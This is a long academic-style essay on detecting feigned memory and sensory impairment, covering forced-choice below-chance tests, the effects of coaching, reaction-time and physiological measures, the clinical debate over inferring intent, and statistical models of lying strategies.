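People change their strategy when they think they are taking a different kind of test. In *Strategy and Misdirection in Forced Choice Memory Performance Testing in Deception Detection* (2017), half the participants took a forced-choice test made to look like a polygraph examination, which produced strategies and behaviour that the ordinary test had not. Orthey, Palena and colleagues (2019) tested 120 people, some of whom had knowledge of a mock crime to hide, in *Effects of time pressure on strategy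 selection and strategy execution*. Those under time pressure chose much the same strategies as the others, but were worse at producing the random-looking mixture of answers they intended. Time pressure may therefore make mixers easier to catch without reducing their number.

### What coaching changes

The 2018 experiment mainly examined what happens when liars know how the test works. Half of the 104 participants explored a terrorist's flat in virtual reality and examined the objects they would later be asked about. The other half explored a different flat as estate agents. All of them then had to convince the police that they had never been in the terrorist's flat, which was a lie only for the first group. The test had 20 questions with two pictures each. Before it began, half of each group read advice from an imaginary attorney, who explained that liars give themselves away by picking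 the wrong answers and that innocent people score at chance.

All 26 coached liars mixed right and wrong answers, and the below-chance rule caught two of them. Yet when the researchers later asked for honest answers, the liars got 95 percent right on average, and none scored below 80 percent. In an earlier experiment on faked amnesia, which the researchers cite, the rule caught 58 percent of naive liars and none of the coached ones.

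Orthey and colleagues had prepared for this by switching the right answer between left and right on successive questions. An innocent person who wants to look random will tend to switch sides often. Because the right answer also switches sides, her runs of right or wrong answers will be longer than chance would produce. A liar who wants an even mixture of right and wrong answers will tend to alternate between right and wrong. The number of runs distinguished coached liars from coached innocents with an area under the ROC curve of .69. When the researchers applied the below-chance rule first and the runs test second, they caught 11 of the 26 coached liars and wrongly flagged one innocent person. They concede that these figures may be too favourable, because they used the same innocent people to set the cut-offs and to test them.

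The design that helps to catch coached liars also makes the below-chance rule more likely to flag innocent people, which they don't discuss. A guesser's score is predictable only if a fresh coin toss decides each trial, but here the right answer alternates between left and right. An innocent person who strictly alternates too will get all 20 answers right or all 20 wrong. If she switches sides 60 percent of the time, the standard deviation of her score rises from about 2.2 to 2.7, and her chance of getting 5 or fewer right rises from about 2 percent to about 5 percent.

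Coaching is a realistic worry, since 48 percent of US lawyers in a survey cited by Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, thought they should tell clients about psychological tests. Rüsseler and colleagues gave 123 students and young professionals sealed instructions a week before testing. One group was told to do its best, and three were told to fake brain damage from a car accident. Of those three, one got no further help, one got a list of typical symptoms, and one got the list plus advice on taking the tests. The advice was that a task that looks easy is probably easy even for patients, so they should do about equally well on every task and avoid doing too badly. The researchers also tested 33 patients with head injuries, most of them severe, who had no lawsuit and did their best.

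On each of 100 trials, the participants saw a simple line drawing and then had to say which of two complex drawings contained it.

| Group | Average correct out of 100 | d′ from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Did their best | 97.6 | 2.8 |
| Feigned without help | 88.1 | 1.7 |
| Feigned with symptom list | 85.1 | 1.5 |
| Feigned with symptom list and test advice | 93.7 | 2.2 |
| Patients | 97.8 | 2.8 |

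These feigners scored well above chance, so the below-chance rule would have missed nearly all of them. They were imitating a damaged memory rather than a total loss of memory, and someone who claims only to have a poor memory can get most answers right without contradicting that claim. They could be detected because they scored lower than patients with serious injuries. The advice about tests helped the feigners avoid detection, but knowing the symptoms didn't.

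The best-known figures from this experiment are detection rates of 88.1 percent without test advice and 67.7 percent with it. They come from flagging anyone with fewer than 98 right answers, which also flags 27 percent of the patients and 46 percent of the healthy people who did their best. A cut-off of fewer than 95 is more usable because it flags 10 percent of the patients and none of those healthy people, but the detection rates fall to 62.7 and 42 percent.

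Even a general warning that the examiner might try to detect malingering has some effect on feigners' scores. In *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures* (2000), warned feigners scored better on a forced-choice task than unwarned feigners, but worse than people who did their best.

### Hits and false alarms in feigned amnesia

Forced-choice tests yield a single total, whereas yes/no tests separate hits from false alarms. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, volunteers saw 20 faces for five seconds each and then judged whether each of 40 faces was old or new. Those told to feign pretended to have memory problems caused by depression. The experimenters also had results on the same test from 13 hospital patients with dementia. The d′ and c values here are rough because they are calculated from each group's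 average hit and false-alarm rates.

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did their best | .86 | .10 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Told to feign | .52 | .35 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Patients with dementia | .77 | .35 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

The experimenters expected feigners mainly to deny faces they had seen, because laypeople tend to imagine that everything looks new to someone with a bad memory. The feigners did reject many old faces, but they also accepted many new ones. If their memories were as good as the honest group's, they could have produced these averages by denying 45 percent of the faces they recognised and accepting 33 percent of those they didn't. That is fairly close to lying at random in both directions, which explains why d′ fell sharply while c hardly changed.

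The feigners accepted 6.95 new faces on average, but few of them may have been close to that number. The standard deviation was 4.74, so some must have accepted hardly any and others more than half.

Feigners and patients had almost identical false-alarm rates, but the feigners missed more of the old faces. The patients recognised most of them but also found new faces familiar. A cut-off of more than 9 misses out of 20, which the experimenters had already chosen in a study of real claimants, caught 14 of the 20 feigners and flagged none of the honest volunteers or dementia patients. A cut-off based only on overall discrimination could have caught just 7 of the feigners without flagging any patient with dementia.

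The volunteers also took the Test of Memory Malingering, a forced-choice test. As *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* explains, people see 50 line drawings, then choose between each one and a new drawing, and are told after every choice whether they were right. This test detected 16 of the 20 feigners, and the two tests together detected 18. But eight feigners guessed that the Test of Memory Malingering was meant to catch them, while nobody identified the faces test as having that purpose. A person who recognizes the purpose of a test can do well on it and feign on the others.

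### Performance curves

Examiners can also mix easy and hard questions and see how performance changes with difficulty. Orthey and colleagues describe a 1991 forced-choice test by Frederick and Foster, in which examinees identified relationships among abstract figures over 100 trials. Patients with real cognitive impairments could solve the easiest items, while the hardest were so difficult that healthy people could only guess. An honest person's accuracy starts high and declines gradually towards chance as the items get harder. How soon and how steeply it declines depends on the person's ability. Feigners did worse than chance on the easy items and rose towards chance on the hard ones.

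The reason is that nobody can deliberately miss a question without knowing the answer. Suppose a feigner would honestly get a share p of items right at some level of difficulty, and reverses a share q of her answers at random. The share she actually gets right is

½ + (1 − 2q)(p − ½)

This is the formula for random lying from earlier, applied to one level of difficulty at a time.

| Lie rate q | Easy items (p = .98) | Medium (p = .84) | Hard (p = .69) | Impossible (p = .50) |
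|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .98 | .84 | .69 | .50 |
| .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| .75 | .26 | .33 | .41 | .50 |
| 1 | .02 | .16 | .31 | .50 |

All the rows meet at .50 on the impossible items, where lying has no effect. With a lie rate above one half, accuracy falls as the items get easier, a pattern that no genuine loss of ability would produce. The examiner learns more from this pattern than from the total score alone. If a test contains many hard items, a feigner who reverses every easy answer may still have a total near one half, but her errors will be on the questions that everyone else gets right.

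Someone who lies on half the trials produces a flat curve, as does a person who knows nothing. This may look suspicious when a patient can hold a conversation, since such a patient should manage the easiest items. But on a task such as telling red from green, a person who is guessing also produces a flat curve. Orthey and colleagues therefore varied how hard the trials looked, not how hard they would be for someone with the claimed impairment.

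In *The validity of the letter memory test*, Greub and Suhr (2006) studied a memory test that appears to get harder as the strings of letters people must remember get longer and the number of wrong options increases. They found the test a viable option among measures of feigned memory loss.

### Measures that do not depend on the chosen answer

Liars choose their answers, but they have less control over how fast they respond and how their bodies react. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 48 people pressed a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They averaged about 230 milliseconds in three honest sessions held a week apart. In a fourth session, Woods and colleagues asked them to imitate a patient with a mild head injury, and their average rose to 453 milliseconds.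 Eighty-three percent of them exceeded a cut-off that none had exceeded when doing their best.

Reaction times also became erratic, with each person's standard deviation typically about 45 milliseconds in the honest sessions and 172 in the feigned one. A few feigners reacted to the bull's-eye in less time than they needed to press the button in a separate finger-tapping task.

Woods and colleagues argue that even an expert would struggle to fake this test. An average participant has to add at least about 45 milliseconds to look impaired but no more than 84 to escape detection, and honest reactions already vary by about 53 milliseconds from trial to trial. I find the point about variation weak because the cut-off applies to an average over 100 trials, and chance variation moves that average by only about 5 milliseconds. An expert's main difficulty would be judging how much she was slowing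 down, but no experts took the test. The cut-off can also flag honest patients. One of four patients with severe brain injuries exceeded it, although nothing else in that patient's results suggested feigning.

The feigners in Rüsseler and colleagues' experiment were also slow to answer. Their group averages ranged from 1,130 to 1,657 milliseconds, compared with 870 for the patients and 579 for the honest volunteers. These averages include only correct answers, so the feigners took about two to three times as long as honest volunteers even when they told the truth. This may be because a person who lies on some trials has to decide on every trial whether to lie, or they may have slowed down on purpose to look impaired.

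Slow responses suggest that a person isn't doing her best, but they don't show what she knows. Skin conductance, which increases slightly when a person sweats, can provide evidence of knowledge if the questions are well designed. In a concealed information test, the examiner names several equally plausible items, one of which was part of the crime, and records the reaction to each. Suppose there are six questions with five options each. An innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the correct option on any one question, and a less than 2 percent chance of doing so on four or more. A guilty person will tend to react more strongly to the items he recognises, whatever he says.

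Meijer and colleagues combined skin conductance with forced-choice answers in 2007. The coaching experiment borrowed their two-step procedure, which applies a second criterion only to people who pass the first.

Psychologists use brain waves in much the same way. Electrodes on the scalp can record the P300, a positive wave that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare and meaningful stimulus. A man who pretends to have forgotten his birthday may show a larger P300 to that date than to others, even while he presses the button for "unfamiliar". J. Peter Rosenfeld and other psychologists have applied this idea to feigned amnesia. In the related old/new effect, the brain's response is on average more positive to items a person recognises than to new ones.

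In signal detection theory, these measures are a second evidence variable, and the examiner applies his own criterion to it. The reasoning about minimum knowledge also applies here. A reliable difference between a person's reactions to the murder weapon and to equally plausible alternatives shows knowledge, but its absence doesn't show ignorance. The difference may be too small to measure in one person, or a liar may obscure it by secretly pressing a toe to the floor whenever an irrelevant item appears. An innocent person may also show the difference if they recognise the weapon from a newspaper report.

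### Volunteers with little at stake

Unlike some real claimants, none of these volunteers risked losing a pension. Orthey and colleagues gave their students five euros or course credit, and the volunteers in the face-recognition experiment received ten euros. Rüsseler and colleagues gave their students course credit and the young professionals nothing. They warn that money is known to affect how patients perform, and that their volunteers were probably more intelligent than average. Such people might feign more skilfully than most claimants, but they had less reason to try hard.

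The experimenters in the face-recognition study think that volunteers exaggerate more and behave in a less organised way than claimants do, which would make both of their tests look better than they are. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of feigning are broadly similar. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients*, gave a forced-choice memory test to healthy volunteers who feigned and to brain-injured patients whose results were invalid, and both groups performed very poorly. According to *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*, symptom questionnaires show large effects both in studies of volunteers and in studies of suspected feigners, but the effects shrink to moderate when the volunteers received some education beforehand.

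The experimenter's instructions also influence which strategy people choose. In the colour-blindness experiment, 73 of the 79 students who followed the instructions mixed right and wrong answers, compared with about half in the group's other studies. Orthey and colleagues had included the warning about tests partly to encourage this mixing. So the proportions of people who comply, avoid or mix depend on what they have heard about the test, and may differ among people with a real claim.

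We saw earlier that someone who dislikes lying does best to save her lies for the trials on which she is surest. The volunteers had little reason to limit their lies in this way, because the experimenter had asked them to deceive. A claimant who feels guilty about every false answer, or fears prosecution for it, may produce a different pattern of errors.

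## Clinical and forensic cases of below-chance answers

An examiner in a clinic or courtroom usually has no honest session to compare a person's answers with. Clinicians therefore use forced-choice tests, in which a score reliably below chance is evidence that the person has the ability they claim to lack.

### Blindness, deafness and lost memories

Physicians first used this method on patients they thought might be sincere. Slick (1996), in *The Victoria Symptom Validity Test*, traces it to Grosz and Zimmerman's 1965 work on hysterical blindness. "Hysterical" was then the usual word for an unintentional loss of function with no physical cause. Psychiatrists later called this conversion disorder, and many doctors now call it functional neurological disorder.

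Grosz and Zimmerman's test offered three choices on each trial, so a blind person would guess correctly about a third of the time. They warned that the test could detect influences other than physical disease but couldn't show whether a patient was hysterical or malingering (faking for an external reward such as money or a shorter sentence).

Giving the patient a hint about the test wouldn't necessarily show whether he is lying. Suppose someone tells him that a blind man would get a third of the answers right, and his score then rises from a tenth to a third. His answers evidently depend on what he believes about blindness, just as the coached liars' answers in the virtual-reality experiment depended on what they believed about innocent people. But beliefs about an illness may also shape the symptoms of a patient who isn't lying.

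Pankratz, Fausti and Peed extended the method to claimed deafness in 1975 and proposed it for both hysterical and malingering patients. In such a hearing test, an examiner might flash a light twice, play a tone during one of the flashes and ask which flash had the tone. A deaf person would have to guess. Pankratz later used the method for claimed numbness and then, in 1983, for claimed memory loss. His memory test used two lights of different colours. The patient had to remember for 15 seconds which one had come on, while doing a distracting task.

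A test this simple may catch only naive liars, so later designers tried to make easy tests look hard. In Hiscock and Hiscock's version (1989), the patient studies a five-digit number for five seconds and, after a delay, chooses between it and another number. The two always differ in the first or last digit. The delay increases from 5 to 10 to 15 seconds, and the examiner says the longer delays make the task harder for people with memory problems. Slick reports that healthy children as young as five have scored perfectly.

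Hiscock and Hiscock's patient scored at chance in the first block of 24 trials and below chance in the next two. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because a patient who forgot the answers over a longer delay would guess and still score around chance. His below-chance scores are therefore stronger evidence that he remembered the answers than his first score is.

### What the binomial test measures

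If a person guesses on 50 two-choice questions, the probability of exactly k right answers is C(50, k)/2⁵⁰, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 50. Summing over k gives a probability of about .03 for 18 or fewer right answers and about .06 for 19 or fewer, so 18 is the highest score that counts as below chance at the usual .05 level. For a block of 24 trials, the highest such score is 7.

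A score of 18 shows very little about how much the person knows. We can be 95 percent confident only that she could get at least 51 percent right if she tried. For someone with 5 right answers, that minimum rises to 80 percent. The difference matters when defendants claim an intellectual disability. Denney (2008), in *Negative Response Bias and Malingering during Neuropsychological Assessment in Criminal Forensic Settings*, describes using the Validity Indicator Profile, a forced-choice test with items adapted from intelligence tests. Some defendants got so many questions wrong that they showed abilities well above the level they claimed.

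Someone who answers every question wrongly scores below chance at the 5% level after five two-choice questions or eight three-choice questions. Detecting someone who avoids the right answer only some of the time takes many more questions. The table covers a woman who knows every answer and lies on randomly chosen questions.

| Lie rate | Share right in the long run | Chance of 18 or fewer right out of 50 | Questions needed for an 80 percent chance of detection |
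|---|---|---|---|
| .75 | .25 | .97 | about 23 |
| .65 | .35 | .62 | about 70 |
| .60 | .40 | .34 | about 160 |
| .55 | .45 | .13 | about 620 |

Hiscock and Hiscock's test has 72 questions and takes 30 to 40 minutes, and Slick says that patients find it extremely tedious. Reliably catching someone who lies on 55 percent of the trials would take 620 questions, or about five hours at that pace, which is too long for a practical test.

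An examiner can instead give several tests, but each one is another opportunity for a guesser to score below chance by bad luck. On one 50-question test the risk is about 3 percent. It rises to 9 percent if he gives three such tests and counts a low score on any of them, and to 28 percent if he gives ten. Splitting one test into parts creates the same problem. Slick's own test, the Victoria Symptom Validity Test, has 24 questions that look easy and 24 that look hard, and its scoring program compares each half and the total with chance.

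Deciding in advance to pool the results would be better. On 150 questions, 64 or fewer right answers count as below chance. A guesser would score that low about 4 percent of the time, while the woman who lies on 60 percent of the trials would do so about 77 percent of the time.

The 3 percent figure is the risk that a guesser scores below chance. It isn't the probability that a person with such a score was guessing, which also depends on how many of the people tested were guessing. Denney argues that the false alarms matter less than they seem to, because examiners never give these tests to people with no ability. He has a good point about easy memory tests, since a patient who honestly gets 80 percent right has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring 18 or fewer out of 50.

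A man who is really blind has to guess in a vision test, and so does an innocent suspect when the police ask about details of a burglary. Suppose the police test 100 suspects, of whom 90 are innocent and guess, and 10 are guilty and lie on three quarters of the questions. If the police flag scores of 18 or lower, they will flag about 10 guilty suspects and 3 innocent ones, so nearly a quarter of those flagged will be innocent. If they flag only scores of 13 or lower, they will catch about six of the guilty suspects and almost never flag an innocent one.

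### How often real claimants score below chance

Most patients and claimants do not score below chance, though the share who do varies widely by setting. *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"* (Erdodi, 2023) examined 470 patients from mixed clinical samples in the United States and Canada who had taken the Test of Memory Malingering, which uses 50 drawings, and a forced-choice test of memory for a word list. None of them scored below chance on either test.

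The rates among criminal defendants are much higher. Denney and Frederick estimated in 1998 that 25 percent of people who claimed amnesia in criminal cases scored below chance. In a later study, 22 percent of 105 defendants scored below chance. US federal courts had referred them for evaluation, and their cognitive abilities were in doubt. Each defendant took several validity measures, which may have raised the figure a little, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain so many below-chance scores.

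The stakes are probably part of the explanation, since a defendant may face years in prison. The claim itself may matter too. A man who says he remembers nothing about a crime has to look completely ignorant, and he can easily score below chance if he tries to do so by avoiding the right answers. People who claim only a poor memory, as Rüsseler and colleagues' feigners did, have no reason to score that low. On the Portland Digit Recognition Test, another test with five-digit numbers, malingerers average about 56 to 76 percent correct, according to *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures*. Patients with brain damage average 78 to 85 percent.

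For this reason most validity tests also have a cut-off well above chance, which far more people fail. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6 percent of claimants had abnormal scores on such tests. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) reviewed 1,300 evaluations from a forensic practice in Kentucky and found that 24.4 percent of the people had failed at least three validity scales, some of them symptom questionnaires. It counted all of these people as malingering but did not report how many had scored below chance.

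### Poor scores that are still above chance

The usual cut-off on the Test of Memory Malingering is 45 out of 50, and a score of 18 or less is below chance. Clinicians argue mostly about the scores in between. In *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, Bigler (2014) accepts that a below-chance score shows that a person knew the right answers and deliberately chose the wrong ones, but he objects to interpreting a score of 44, or even 40, in a similar way. A score of 40 is still 80 percent correct, and he estimates that in some samples as many as 20 percent of brain-injured patients score below the cut-off but substantially above chance.

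Bigler describes a man with a severe brain injury from a head-on car crash. Scans showed bleeding in the left frontal and right parietal lobes, and his family said he had become apathetic. Two years later his IQ was 112 and his memory score was 108, both slightly above average. On one validity test he scored exactly at the cut-off, and on another he got 78 percent right when he needed 85. He also scored high on a depression questionnaire and told the examiner he didn't care about things.

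Bigler suggests that damage to brain areas that support motivation and attention could have caused the errors. This is plausible, but the man was also in a lawsuit when he took the tests, so the case can't show whether the errors were deliberate.

Erdodi, by contrast, concludes from his data that the below-chance rule is far too strict, because most people with invalid results pass it. Over 95 percent of the patients who passed all the other validity tests had perfect scores on the forced-choice tests, so counting even a single error on either of the two tests as a failure gave a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. The only patients who scored at chance had failed at least two other validity tests.

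One weakness of his argument is that he uses other validity tests to identify invalid results. A patient who fails one easy test because of apathy or poor attention may fail another for the same reason, so agreement between the tests doesn't prove that he was feigning. The same weakness affects Denney's argument for combining tests. Denney calculates that if each of three tests wrongly flags 10 percent of honest patients, only one honest patient in 1,000 should fail all three. He acknowledges that this calculation treats the tests as nearly independent. It also assumes that the 10 percent error rate holds for the kind of patient being tested, but he cites a study in which 76 percent of patients with dementia fell below the standard cut-off on the Test of Memory Malingering. By contrast, all 40 of Erdodi's patients with dementia scored above chance.

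How strongly a failed cut-off suggests feigning also depends on how common feigning is among the people tested. Denney describes a test that catches 80 percent of feigners and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. If 20 percent of the people tested are feigning, about two thirds of those who fail are feigners. If 70 percent are feigning, 95 percent of those who fail are feigners. He believes that more than half of the defendants referred for this kind of testing perform badly in ways their impairments don't explain, but his estimate comes largely from the same kinds of tests, so any errors in those tests also affect the estimate.

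### From information to intent

Many neuropsychologists treat a below-chance score as near-proof of deceit, at least when the person has something to gain. Pankratz and Erickson called it a possible "smoking gun of intent" in 1990. By 2007 Larrabee and colleagues considered it well established that such a score is definitive evidence of deliberate exaggeration, even in a patient with real brain damage. Denney recommends a paper by Frederick and Speed, also from 2007, on what these scores mean.

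A sufficiently low score on a properly randomised test is evidence that a person's answers carry information about the correct ones. Showing that she has access to this information, or that she intends to deceive, requires further evidence.

Information can influence people's choices even when they can't report it. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess correctly about objects there more often than chance. This shows that accurate choices don't require the experience of seeing, though it doesn't explain why someone would avoid the right answer. *Deciphering the Neural Signature of Conversion Blindness* describes increased activity in frontal and parietal regions, together with suppressed responses in the visual areas connected to them. If suppressed areas still pass on some information, a patient with conversion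 blindness may respond to a light that he doesn't experience. He might feel vaguely uneasy about one of two options and choose the other. If the unease tends to come with the right option, he will score below chance. This is speculation, and a brain scan can't show that it happens.

In *Cochlear, brain stem, and cortical evoked responses in nonorganic hearing loss*, Sohmer, Bauberger-Tell and colleagues recorded electrical responses to sound in 30 people whose deafness seemed to have no physical cause. The recordings helped to establish the quietest sound each person's hearing system could detect, regardless of what the person reported. But the researchers also relied on psychiatric evaluation to sort these people into groups, one of which consisted of conscious malingerers.

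Even proof that a person has an ability and uses it doesn't establish that they intend to deceive. In Hoover's sign, a patient with functional weakness can't push one heel down into the bed when a doctor asks, but the same leg pushes down with normal force when the patient concentrates on lifting the other one. Yogarajah, Teodoro and Agrawal (2026) explain in *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* that the weakness gets worse when the patient pays attention to it and improves when attention goes elsewhere. The sign shows that the leg works, but it doesn't distinguish a patient with this disorder from someone who is faking. Yogarajah and colleagues describe below-chance scores as only "possible evidence" of intentional exaggeration, and say that no test can identify intentional symptoms with confidence.

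Denney reports a related objection from the neuropsychologist Kyle Boone, who points out that the first forced-choice tests were meant to identify conversion disorder, and that some severely impaired patients in published cases scored below chance with no reason to feign. Denney answers that a few low scores are bound to occur by chance, and that the early patients may have been feigning, since psychiatrists at the time were inclined to see unconscious motives. That may be true, but nobody could independently check what those patients intended, so their cases can't settle the question.

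Patients with functional disorders seldom score below chance, which is better support for inferring intent from a below-chance score. *A unifying theory for cognitive abnormalities in functional neurological disorders* reviews studies in which between 48.8 and 100 percent of such patients passed validity tests, and finds that they rarely scored below chance. Bigler cites a study of 43 people with medically unexplained symptoms and no lawsuit, in which 11 percent failed a validity test but nobody scored at or below chance. In *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures*, only 2 to 8 percent of each group failed the validity test, and the patients did not differ significantly from the comparison groups.

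Suppose that 20 percent of feigners and 1 percent of patients with functional disorders score below chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If an examiner sees equal numbers of both, the odds are 20 to 1 that a person with such a score is feigning. In a neurology clinic with ten functional patients for every feigner, the odds fall to 2 to 1. The 1 percent is a guess, and studies may understate the true figure for two reasons. Most of their volunteers have no claim to defend, and doctors who take a below-chance score as proof of malingering will never count a patient with such a score as having a functional disorder.

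Pankratz proposed avoiding the problem by removing intent from the diagnosis of malingering. He argued that examiners can't measure intentions reliably, and that we call people shoplifters without asking how much control they had. Slick replied that clinicians do distinguish shoplifting from kleptomania, a disorder involving an overwhelming impulse to steal, and that the two call for different responses. He conceded that judgments about what goes on in someone's mind are uncertain, but said that much of clinical practice depends on them.

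Under the criteria for malingering that Slick, Sherman and Iverson published in 1999, a "definite" case requires a below-chance score, a substantial external incentive, and no convincing psychological, psychiatric or neurological explanation. The incentive matters because some people deceive doctors without wanting money or a lighter sentence. Patients with factitious disorder fake symptoms on purpose out of a psychological need to be ill, so proof of deliberate deception would not make them malingerers.

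Yogarajah and colleagues think that only a confession, or a major conflict between what a person claims and what others see them do, can definitively establish feigning. They allow for small conflicts because people with real disorders misjudge their own symptoms. In a study of patients who wore motion sensors for five days, those with functional tremor overestimated how long they had trembled by 65 percent, and those whose tremor had a physical cause overestimated it by 28 percent. But patients with functional disorders generally know whether they can sometimes walk. If a man says he can never walk and a video shows him playing football, the video is evidence that he has misrepresented something he knows about himself.

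## Statistical models that include the strategy

Examiners seldom have a video that contradicts a claimant, so they usually have to work from the claimant's answers. Defenders of signal detection theory reasonably argue that lying undermines only part of the theory. The theory describes a person's evidence separately from how the person turns it into answers, and only the second description is wrong for a liar. We could therefore keep the description of the evidence, add a model of how the person might be lying, and estimate both.

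The simplest model of this kind adds the lie rate q to the true d′ and c. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the rates the examiner observes are

H = q + (1 − 2q) · Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = q + (1 − 2q) · Φ(−d′/2 − c)

This gives three unknowns and two observed numbers, so many combinations of values fit perfectly. The examiner needs more data, and each kind of data helps only if he makes a further assumption.

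### What could identify a lie rate

Very bright flashes provide the most direct estimate of q. Suppose a woman has H = .67 and F = .33 on faint flashes, and the examiner mixes in some flashes that anyone with working eyes would see. If she denies seeing a quarter of these, he can set q to .25. The formulas then give honest rates of .84 and .16, and a true d′ of 2. But he has assumed that she lies equally often about bright and faint flashes, and that she can see every bright one. If she has a blind patch in her visual field, she might honestly miss a quarter of the bright flashes.

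An eye test from before her accident would supply d′ and c, leaving only q to estimate. Using those values assumes her sight hasn't changed since, which she disputes.

Confidence ratings appear to provide enough data to fit the model. Four ratings yield six independent proportions, three from lit trials and three from unlit trials, and the model has five unknowns: d′, three criteria and q. Random lying also leaves a trace in the ratings. If the woman reverses a quarter of her ratings, "sure on" can be at most three times as common on lit trials as on unlit ones, however strict her criterion for using it. The ratio has no such limit for an honest person with weak sight.

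Her ratings differ only slightly from those of a less sensitive honest observer, though. If her true d′ is 2 and she is sure when the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the midpoint, she says "sure on" on about 38 of 100 lit trials and 14 of 100 unlit ones. An honest woman with a d′ of 0.88 who says "sure on" equally often on unlit trials would say it on about 43 of 100 lit ones. I estimate that telling the two women apart reliably would take roughly 2,000 trials. The method also assumes that the liar reverses her ratings equally often at every level of confidence.

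Repeating the test can't determine a person's honest ROC point, even if only the lie rate changes between sessions. Random lying moves the point along a straight line through the centre of the plot, so every session falls on that line. Any honest point further out along it fits the sessions equally well, with higher lie rates. Three sessions therefore can't determine the five unknowns, even though they give six numbers, and more sessions only add points on the same line.

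The examiner would do better to change the payoffs between sessions so that the woman's criterion moves. If she lies at random, her observed d′ will change with her criterion, whereas an honest woman's would stay the same if her evidence distributions had equal variances. The examiner must then assume that the variances are equal and that new payoffs don't change how often she lies.

### Mixtures of honest and other trials

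A lie rate is a simple case of a mixture model, in which some trials follow one process and some another, and the analyst doesn't know which trials are which. DeCarlo (2002), in *Signal Detection Theory With Finite Mixture Distributions*, used the idea for honest people whose attention wanders. In the memory experiments he examined, people studied a list of words and later judged whether each test word was old or new. DeCarlo assumed that a word they hadn't attended to would seem as unfamiliar as a new one. If λ is the share of old words that received attention, and we measure c from the mean of the new words, then

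H = λ · Φ(d′ − c) + (1 − λ) · Φ(−c)

F = Φ(−c)

He fitted this model to published confidence ratings from experiments that showed each word for between 50 and 400 milliseconds. The estimate of λ was .69 at 400 milliseconds, .50 at 200, .31 at 100 and .18 at 50, though the last was not reliably different from zero. We would expect this decline if λ measures attention, since people are more likely to miss words that appear only briefly.

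But a model without any missed words fitted about equally well. It assumed that all the old words became more familiar, but by varying amounts, which widened their distribution. For the 400-millisecond words, the mixture model scored 13,896 and this model 13,898 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 13,950 for the standard equal-variance model. The psychologist Gregory Ashby notes that, in general, one-process and two-process models can predict similar ROC curves, although they make different assumptions about what happens in the mind.

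DeCarlo's model can't produce a hit rate below the false-alarm rate, because an old word can at worst seem new. The *Microstate Response Model* (2026) contains a related proof about test questions. If the chance of a right answer rises with ability in every group, and the groups' shares are the same at every level of ability, then that chance also rises in the mixture. The same algebra holds with evidence in place of ability. Fitting below-chance answers therefore requires a component that reverses the honest answer. Fitting the woman who lies only when she is sure also requires a lie rate that depends on her evidence.

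Even a model with a reversed component can't separate lying from inattention when the lie rate is below one half. Suppose one woman reverses a quarter of her answers at random, while another with the same eyesight stops watching on half the trials and tosses a coin. Half of the tosses match what the second woman would have said if she had watched, so she also gives the opposite of her honest answer on a quarter of the trials, and the two women's answers follow the same probabilities. Similarly, a sighted man who denies 60 percent of the flashes he sees answers exactly like a man who looks away from 60 percent of them and honestly reports seeing nothing.

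This equivalence fails once the lie rate exceeds one half, because random guessing cannot make someone wrong more often than right. A skilled imitator will avoid lying that often. If she answers as an honest woman with a d′ of 0.88 would, the model fits her answers very well and estimates that she told few lies or none.

### Estimating when the rule changed

Unlike these mixtures, hidden Markov models use the order of the trials. They assume that the responder is always in one of a few states, each with its own rule for answering, and has some chance of moving to a different state after each trial. The analyst can't observe the states but can use the answers to calculate how probable each one is.

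Suppose a woman answers 84 percent of trials correctly when honest and 16 percent when she reverses her answers. She has a 2 percent chance of switching between these two strategies before each trial, and we are sure she has been honest so far. If her next answer is wrong, the probability that she has switched rises to about 10 percent. It is 40 percent after two wrong answers in a row, 78 percent after three and 95 percent after four. An analyst with the complete record can also use later answers to judge when she switched.

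Neuroscientists have used such models to study decisions in animals. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes one in which each state has a set of weights for how much the stimulus, recent choices and recent rewards influence the next choice. Mice had an engaged state, in which they relied heavily on the stimulus, and biased states, in which they often made errors. A state typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and many mice switched several times in a session. Errors that had looked like scattered lapses of attention may therefore have come from long periods in which the mice followed a different rule.

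*Diurnal rhythms of choice* compared this model in rats with one in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision. For every rat, the two models agreed about the states more than expected by chance. In two rats the researchers examined closely, the states differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus influenced the choice, which they interpreted as a difference in engagement with the task.

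The word "engaged" is the researchers' interpretation, since the model estimates only weights and switching times. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* looked for evidence beyond the mice's choices. The mice ran on a wheel and had long pauses between trials, so they ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. Their arousal and movements helped predict how they performed. An examiner testing a person might similarly record yawning or where the person was looking.

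Unlike a mouse, a person may fail on purpose, for example to gain a pension. If a person's answers stop depending on the lamp for fifty trials, she may be tired or may be deliberately answering at random, and the stimulus has a weight near zero in both cases. A clearly negative weight is harder to attribute to inattention. *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* (Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues, 2024) applies a related model to people who fill in short questionnaires several times a day, and estimates when they move between attentive and careless answering. The model is designed to detect only carelessness, not other departures from honest answering.

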